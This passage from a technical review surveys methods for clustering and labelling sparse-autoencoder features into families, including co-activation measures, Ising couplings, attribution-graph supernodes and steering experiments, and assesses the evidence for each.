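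A lobe with thousands of members is too broad to distinguish "has" from "have", but it could serve as the top level of an index. The 256-token block partly explains why the groups are so broad. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts joint activation in textbooks by sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. Features for violins and bows might activate together in the same sentence, while features for violins and Vienna might do so only in the same chapter. As the unit gets longer, families reflect shared subject matter more than shared meaning, so a summary should state which unit the researchers used.

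### Why the two methods disagree

Features with a high decoder cosine aren't necessarily active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out and Suvorikova and colleagues' examples showed earlier. O'Neill and colleagues found families based on joint activation in their dictionaries, but no meaningful clusters in the matrix of decoder directions.

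Li and colleagues found more agreement between methods. When they also clustered their features by decoder cosine, the clusters matched the lobes better than chance by 954 standard deviations. That rules out coincidence but doesn't measure how close the match is, since even slight agreement across 16,000 features would be statistically clear. The agreement is also about coarse groups, so two methods can both separate code from prose and still disagree about which features belong with "violin".

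Some features belong in the same family but are seldom active on the same token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. A language model may represent the days as points around a closed curve, and a dictionary may cover the curve with several features, each active on one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. The features for Monday and Thursday might then never be active on the same token, and their directions need not be similar.

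To find such families, they use the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

$$P(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{s}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{s}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists the values $s_i$ for all features, and each entry $h_i$ of the vector $\mathbf{h}$ accounts for how often a feature is active. Each entry $J_{ij}$ of the symmetric matrix $\mathbf{J}$, called a coupling, measures the direct relation between two features after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together, and strongly negative if they exclude each other more than their frequencies predict. Bhalla and colleagues treat strong couplings of either sign as evidence of a family.

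The researchers compared five measures on nine features of Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when another is) separated the three groups most cleanly. Decoder cosine and the correlation of activation strengths failed to separate them. In a larger search, the Ising method recovered families for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a family they had not looked for, about measurement error and uncertainty in science.

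Nine features make a small test, and HDBSCAN did group the days of the week in GPT-2 by decoder direction. Mutual exclusion is hard to detect for rare features. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 10,000, they should coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap in a sample of 10 million is almost no evidence that they exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training unreliable because features that respond to several things obscure the pattern, but they consider it the best option until dictionaries can represent such concepts directly.

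### Other recent methods

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) groups features of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It links features by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they are active together with what chance would predict. It then applies the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely linked communities in a network, and obtains 141 groups across 18 layers. The groups have recognisable themes, such as immune signalling and metabolism, and cover at least 96% of the live features in every layer.

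That coverage is far higher than HDBSCAN's 10% or less on Gemma, but the algorithms treat outliers differently. Leiden assigns every linked feature to a group, however weak the fit, whereas HDBSCAN can leave outliers ungrouped. Kendiukhov's groups are also large, averaging about 590 features each.

Features can also be grouped by the tokens that appear around their activations. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) built a small network for each of 2,048 GPT-2 features, linking tokens that often occur together near strong activations. They sorted the features into ten clusters by the similarity of these networks. They measured purity, the share of features whose main token type (symbols, letters, digits or a mixture) matched their cluster's.

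Purity was 0.760 for the networks, 0.754 for decoder cosine and 0.854 for token counts, which have an advantage because the test is about types of token. Symbols seem to have been the main type in every decoder cluster. If so, putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would have scored about the same as decoder cosine. The networks isolated some clusters made up mainly of letters, which decoder cosine did not, but the study gives little reason to prefer the networks for general use.

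The newer measures account better for how common features are, and the Ising method can find families whose members exclude one another. Progress on labels is less clear, because these three studies judged their groups by known concepts, gene databases and token types rather than by whether a scorer could predict activations from a family's name.

### Where a summary comes from

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), from Google's PAIR team, shows 16,384 features from Gemma Scope as points on a public two-dimensional map. Colours mark families found by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and a language model named each family. Readers can point at a feature to see its own label, or search for one.

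The map makes it easy to see that many features are devoted to programming and code, a pattern that would be easy to miss in a list of 16,384 separate labels. Hussein and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training data. They give no scores for the group names, so a reader can't tell how many of the points under a name fit it.

A family's name can come from its members' labels, as in O'Neill and colleagues' superfeatures. *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring features, does this without using a language model to write a summary. It joins all the labels in a cluster into one document and picks keywords that are frequent there but not in other clusters. Stock phrases such as "references to" should drop out because they are common across clusters.

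Any method that reads only labels inherits their errors. Suppose each label has an independent 38% chance of being wrong, the failure rate found in the sample of 50 Gemma features mentioned earlier. A family of six would then have about two wrong labels on average, and only a 6% chance of having none. A summary can still be accurate if one label is wrong, but not if several labels share the same mistake. The five coffee features that Ronge and colleagues studied would probably get a fluent summary about coffee drinks, cafés and culture, which would hide the fact that one of them responds to "cup of poison". If the clustering also uses labels, the same errors affect which features are grouped into the family.

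Pooling the members' activating texts avoids this problem but requires careful sampling. If an explainer sees 40 examples from the music family, sampled in proportion to how often each feature is active, about 28 will come from feature A and only three from the orchestra feature. Ten examples from each would represent the family's range more fairly. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) also uses a language model to group the features. The model reads each feature's activating texts and promoted tokens, writes a one-sentence caption for each feature, and then sorts the features into clusters. This seems practical for a short list of features, but not for a whole dictionary in one prompt.

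A summary can also describe what sets a family apart, as in the differential labelling of document clusters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* labels clusters of texts this way, first finding the five features that most distinguish each cluster's texts from all the others. A language model then names all the clusters in one prompt, which requires every name to be different but allows the answer "UNCLEAR". The same prompt could name feature families if it included texts from the families most similar to each one. Without the "UNCLEAR" option, the model would have to give different names even to two families that are the same.

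### Telling a real cluster from a decoy

One test measured whether clusters are coherent enough to recognise. It used clusters of activation vectors from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, instead of SAE features. Clustering first divided the vectors into 64 groups, then repeatedly split each group in two until there were 2,048. In each trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given two sets of 20 snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. It identified the single-cluster set in about 97% of 500 trials, where guessing would give 50%.

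With SAE features in place of clusters, accuracy was about 79%, but the comparison gave the clusters an advantage. At the coarsest level, a cluster's 20 snippets were the most central of about 161,000 candidates. A typical SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets included many weak activations.

The judge never saw a summary, so the 97% doesn't measure whether anyone could write an accurate one. A decoy drawn from 20 clusters is also easy to reject, since the real set only needs to have something in common. When the cluster for verbs split in two, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves. Either half could look coherent next to a random mixture, even if no description could distinguish it from the other half. Three other clusters contain the word "in", one after verbs, one in medical text and one at the start of sentences. Each could pass the decoy test even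 though the summary "the word 'in'" would fit all three.

A test of summaries would give the judge a family's summary, a text from that family and a text from the most similar other family. The texts should come from every member and from the whole activation range. Otherwise, a summary that describes only the most active member could pass the test.

### Choosing a size

There is no single correct size for a family. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which groups short texts by the sets of features they activate, finds that stricter thresholds give smaller and more closely related clusters. *ConceptViz* offers three levels, with 10, 30 and 90 clusters. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, these clusters would average about 1,640, 550 and 180 features. Even a cluster of 180 would be hard to describe in one phrase, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' label scores are for families of about six features.

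Very rare and very common features can distort the groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) groups features of a driving model by how closely their activity correlates across 106,360 road scenes. Before grouping, the researchers removed 125 of the 384 features for being active in under 0.5% of scenes, and one for being active in over half. They then linked pairs with a correlation above 0.35 and tried other thresholds too. Like the cosine cut-off for Mistral, this method can chain together largely unrelated features.

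### Do families survive retraining?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests that broader semantic clusters may recur more consistently than single features when only the random seed changes. This may be because different training runs tile the same concept differently. One run might learn a feature for each day of the week, while another might learn one feature for weekdays and another for the weekend. The features' labels would differ, but "days of the week" would describe both families. Consistent with this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace.

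A direct test would cluster several dictionaries from separate runs and check whether the same families and summaries reappeared. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues report stable clusters, but they kept the dictionary fixed and varied the clustering settings.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for the astronomy dictionary's machine-learning family in the dictionary trained on machine-learning papers. They matched eight features to counterparts by decoder cosine and tested whether the counterparts' labels could predict the original features' activations. The average correlation fell by only 0.07, and most of the loss came from two pairs. The largest drop, 0.47, was for the pair with the highest cosine (0.90), labelled "Automation and Machine Learning" and "Automation in computational processes". The family's topic was present in both dictionaries, but the matched features' labels were not always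 interchangeable.

Families can also be built from stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, reconstruction was almost as good as usual. Families built from such a dictionary would probably change less from run to run, though nobody seems to have tested this.

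### What a flat map distorts

Hussein and colleagues' map uses UMAP, which is designed to keep close neighbours together when reducing many dimensions to two, but can't preserve all the distances. At most three points in a plane can be the same distance from one another, while a space with thousands of dimensions can contain thousands of such points. If the eleven San Francisco features were all equally similar, a flat map would still show some pairs closer together than others, and a reader might see subgroups that don't exist.

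The gaps between groups and the areas the groups cover are also unreliable, because UMAP prioritises local neighbourhoods. A family that looks isolated may have close relatives elsewhere on the map. It is therefore safer to form families in the original space and use the map only to display them. Li and colleagues did this with their lobes, and measured the lobes' agreement with decoder directions separately rather than judging it from the map. A map could similarly help readers by listing each feature's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine next to its family name.

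## Do relational labels help the people who use features?

No study appears to have compared relational labels with isolated ones on a practical task, such as steering a model or searching a collection of texts. There is better evidence that using related features as a group helps. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, steered named groups of features to make a model give the capital of a different US state, and succeeded for 73% of pairs of states. Steering the most influential features without grouping them succeeded for 4%. But steering a group can work even if the group is poorly named, so results like this don't show that the wording of labels matters.

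### Choosing features to steer

Someone who wants a model to talk more about coffee will usually search for features with "coffee" in the label, then steer with one of them. If several fit, isolated labels are little help in choosing between them. For example, Ronge and colleagues steered with three features labelled "references to coffee", and the effects differed.

A contrastive label could help if it described those effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and proposes an efficient way to find features that steer well. One coffee feature might detect mentions of coffee while another makes the model more likely to write about it. The labels "mentions of coffee" and "promotes words about coffee" would show a user that the second is the one to steer with. A contrast based only on activating texts,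 such as "coffee beans rather than espresso drinks", might not show which feature affects the output.

A label can also depend on how strongly one steers. The usual check is to steer one feature at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares several strengths, and also steers with sets of nearly perpendicular features and with random directions. A feature of a Qwen model seems to have a single coherent meaning under the usual check, such as philosophy of mind, but results from the other conditions change the label. A label based on the strongest activating texts may therefore describe when a feature is active but not what steering with it does.

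Another option is to use several features. *ESSI* (2026), a search method for features of image models, takes a ranked list of candidates and returns the first $k$. It trains one classifier to detect the concept from those features and another to detect it from the whole dictionary, then picks the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{first } k \text{ features}) \ge 0.95 \times \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{all features}).$$

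If the whole dictionary gives 90% accuracy on new images, the target is 85.5%. The search stops at 64 features even if it hasn't reached the target. Near-duplicates high on the list could take up places without adding much accuracy, so it would help to know which features they are. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses neighbours in choosing features for steering.

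Similar features also change how hard one should steer. Suppose we add $n$ decoder directions of length 1, each with strength $s$, and every pair has a cosine of $c$. The total change has length

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}.$$

This is $3.3s$ for eleven perpendicular features and $8.1s$ for eleven features with a pairwise cosine of 0.5. Birardi and Paulo found that a strength of 20, a common default for single features, was too high for many of their groups. Most of their successful changes used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Overlapping directions may partly explain why groups needed lower strengths.

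### Supernodes in circuit diagrams

Researchers already routinely group features in circuit diagrams. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to a model's prediction on one prompt. Each feature node represents a feature active at one token, and each link shows how much one node contributed to another. The features usually come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Even after researchers remove the less influential nodes, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. To make it readable, they merge related nodes into named supernodes.

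In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to complete an acronym for a name that included "Digital". Three features responded to that word in different cases and contexts, but only its initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged them. Contrastive labels would have drawn attention to distinctions irrelevant to this prompt.

A supernode is therefore a feature family whose membership depends on the prompt. For a question about Dallas, researchers might merge the features for neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate. They also separate features for a concept from features that promote it in the output. A "Texas" feature is active on text about Texas, while a "say Texas" feature makes "Texas" more likely as the next word. Merging the two would hide a step in the model's calculation.

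Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes tools for steering whole supernodes, so users can test a grouping by changing its members together.

### Automating supernodes

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates the task for 3 to 61 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini first labels each feature in isolation, using five activating texts and the next tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. It then relates the features by comparing their labels in the context of the prompt. It proposes and names supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or removes groups.

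Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In the first test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick out which of ten feature labels belonged to it. In the second, it had to pick the five of ten texts that activated a member.

| Supernodes | Features grouped per graph | Found the member feature | Found the activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|
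| Made by people | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, from the top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, from the top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, from the whole graph | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because the pipeline also uses feature labels to form them. On the second test, they score about the same as the human groups. The other options in both tests came from ungrouped features, so the scores don't show whether a judge could tell the Texas supernode from the Dallas one. The scores also don't compare the names that people and the pipeline chose, because a language model wrote a new description for every supernode from its members' labels.

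Patel and colleagues also tested the pipeline on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas in order to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. Setting the supernode's features to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the supernode labels were too coarse to reveal structure that researchers already knew about. A pipeline that groups features by their isolated labels cannot recover distinctions that those labels leave out.

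Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what they do in the graph before writing any descriptions. They use a model's own MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. For each neuron, they measure how much each input token contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate next token. Let $a$ be the cosine between two neurons' input profiles and $o$ the cosine between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on a prompt is

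$$\frac{2ao}{a+o},$$

or zero if both are zero. Two neurons with the same trigger but opposite effects therefore have a similarity of zero, whereas a simple average could still group them. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

Arora and colleagues also tested descriptions while keeping the groups fixed. For eight human-made supernodes, they used a language model to predict the neurons' inputs and effects from descriptions written by an expert or by another language model. For inputs, the average correlation with the measured values was about the same (0.78 with the expert's descriptions and 0.77 with the model's), but for effects it was higher with the model's descriptions (0.81 against 0.65). The model had an advantage because its result came from the best of 20 descriptions, chosen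 by the same score. These results are evidence about wording, but they don't compare relational labels with isolated ones, because both sets of descriptions covered whole groups.

Steering supported some of the cluster names. The model normally answered the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Removing the cluster called "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect when removed on their own.

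### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo tested named groups more systematically by running each feature on four or five extra prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts. One feature seemed to respond to "is" on the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", usually just before "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and role form a supernode.

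To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppress the first state's groups of features and amplify the second's. They do the same for authors, company founders and painters. The random controls have as many features in each layer as the named groups. The other control uses the most influential features, up to the same total influence.

| Answer to change | Pairs tested | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
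|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair and counted the best result. The random controls had the same advantage, so it can't explain the gap. The names also let the researchers choose which groups to change. Success was 14 to 33 percentage points higher when they changed only the groups for the intermediate step and the answer than when they also changed the group for the input, such as the city.

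The automatic groups performed about as well as human ones. Only the Dallas graph had human labels, so the comparison was limited to changing the other 49 states' answers to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with automatic groups alone, and for 38 with human groups for Texas and automatic groups for the other states. However, the automatic diagram was much larger, with 458 features in eight supernodes, compared with 21 features in five for the human diagram.

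These experiments test names and groups together, because a wrongly named feature also ends up in the wrong group. Birardi and Paulo did not compare their method with other ways of grouping. Forming groups from ordinary isolated labels and repeating the swaps would show how much the extra prompts contribute.

Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because full explanations had proved difficult.

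### Analysing collections of text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses features to study texts rather than the model that processes them. It runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B and records every feature's highest activation in the document. The resulting list of numbers, called an SAE embedding, has one entry for each of 65,536 features. The researchers reused 61,521 labels from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and relabelled features where poor labels might affect a result. Their labelling prompt uses random non-activating texts rather than texts from neighbouring features, so the new labels are isolated too.

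To compare two collections of texts, the researchers find the features whose frequencies differ most between them. They relabel the top 200, and a language model summarises these as at most ten differences. Similar features are a minor problem here because the summary can merge them. Using this method, the researchers found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. The method used between about one-eighth and half as many tokens as having a language model compare the texts directly.

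Near-duplicates are a bigger problem in the search for unexpected correlations. The researchers measure how often features $i$ and $j$ occur together by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\big(p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)\big)}{-\log p_{ij}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of documents that activate feature $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that activate both. Two features that always occur together score 1, so duplicates would fill the top of the list. The researchers therefore keep only pairs with dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". One search kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

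This filter depends on how the labels are worded. If two duplicate features have misleadingly different labels, their correlation looks like a surprising discovery. If two distinct features share a vague label, the filter hides a correlation that may be real. Contrastive labels should reduce the second error but could increase the first by exaggerating small differences. Checking decoder directions too would be safer. Even with isolated labels, the method recovered artificial correlations hidden in 1,000 texts, while a language model found them only inconsistently when the researchers shuffled the texts.

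For clustering, users can keep only the features relevant to their question. The researchers selected the 500 features with labels most similar to "step by step reasoning" and used them to group 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. The clusters reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then", while ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic, such as money or time. The new clusters were useful for a different question, but they were not consistently easier to describe. When a language model assigned solutions to clusters using only the cluster descriptions, its accuracy was 55% to 75% for the reasoning clusters and 42% to 98% for the topic clusters.

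Retrieval works similarly. The system finds features whose labels resemble a query, optionally reranks them with a language model, and scores each document by a weighted sum of those features' activations. On six collections of 10,000 texts, it generally matched or beat the alternatives at finding properties such as tone or reasoning style. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", it retrieved a text that repeated itself, whereas an ordinary embedding retrieved one about loops.

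The closest evidence on wording comes from this retrieval task. Relabelling all the features using web text and chat data improved retrieval on collections similar to those sources. The features had not changed, so better labels can help users find the right ones. But the new labels still described each feature in isolation, and the improvement may have come from more suitable examples.

The same benchmark could test relational labels by changing only the labels and keeping the features, queries and documents fixed. The result might depend on how the labels express a contrast. A search for plucked instruments could return a feature labelled "bowed string instruments, not plucked ones", because embedding models can place a phrase close to its negation. Storing the contrast separately would avoid this, and the language model that reranks the features could still use it.

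### Several features for one human concept

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tests groups of features without using labels for them. It uses images that people had already annotated with concepts, such as a bird's striped belly or the presence of a car. It compares these annotations with the images that activate each feature and chooses up to three features to represent each concept.

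They first choose the feature that best matches the annotations. They then set aside the images it correctly identified and look for the feature that best matches the rest. The group counts as active if any member is active, and the search ends when adding another feature no longer improves the F1 score.

In this invented example, 100 images show a striped belly. Each feature below is also active on five images without one, and no two features share any of these errors.

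| Features | Striped bellies found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0.73 |
| Y | 50, of which X also finds 45 | 0.65 |
| Z | 30, none of which X finds | 0.44 |
| X and Y | 65 | 0.74 |
| X and Z | 90 | 0.90 |

The method pairs X with Z, although Y is better than Z on its own. The pairing suits concepts that have split into several features. It can also repair absorption, because a child feature may cover the images that its parent misses.

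Groups matched the annotations better than single features in all four types of SAE. Part of this advantage follows from the method. When F1 also guides the choice of features, the search starts with the best single feature and never accepts a lower F1, so the group can't score lower on the same images. It is more convincing that the advantage remained after the researchers subtracted the scores of untrained dictionaries matched in the same way.

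They also used an image generator to change one property at a time, then checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For one type of SAE trained on bird images, single features responded less reliably as dictionaries grew beyond 512 features, while groups remained fairly stable. On the everyday scenes, how well a group matched a concept had almost no correlation with how reliably it responded to these changes. A group can match a concept in existing images by responding to something that often appears with it, such as the background.

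### When a small change of wording changes the active features

A group that works on one phrase may not work on a slightly different one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests what happens when a noun gains adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow" to activate new features without switching off those for "shovel". The researchers tested 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel", adding up to five adjectives. If $S_0$ is the set of features active on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set active on it after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

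$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

This was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. Dictionaries that allow exactly $K$ active features must drop one to add another, but the loss also occurred in dictionaries without this limit. Absorption doesn't seem to explain most of the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

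About 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had fallen to around the activation threshold on the noun, and few were strongly suppressed. A group might therefore be more reliable if it included matching features from several layers.

The loss affects single features more than groups that need only one active member. If three features each have an independent 40% chance of switching off, at least one stays active $1-0.4^3 \approx 94\%$ of the time. If they always switch off together, the figure is only 60%. The study doesn't measure which case is closer for features that represent one concept.

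When researchers grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how many active features they shared, the groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the model's original activations. The feature overlap between a category and its members also barely correlated with people's ratings of how typical those members were. A family labelled "birds" may therefore help find text about birds, but the number of its features that are active is a poor measure of how typical a bird is.
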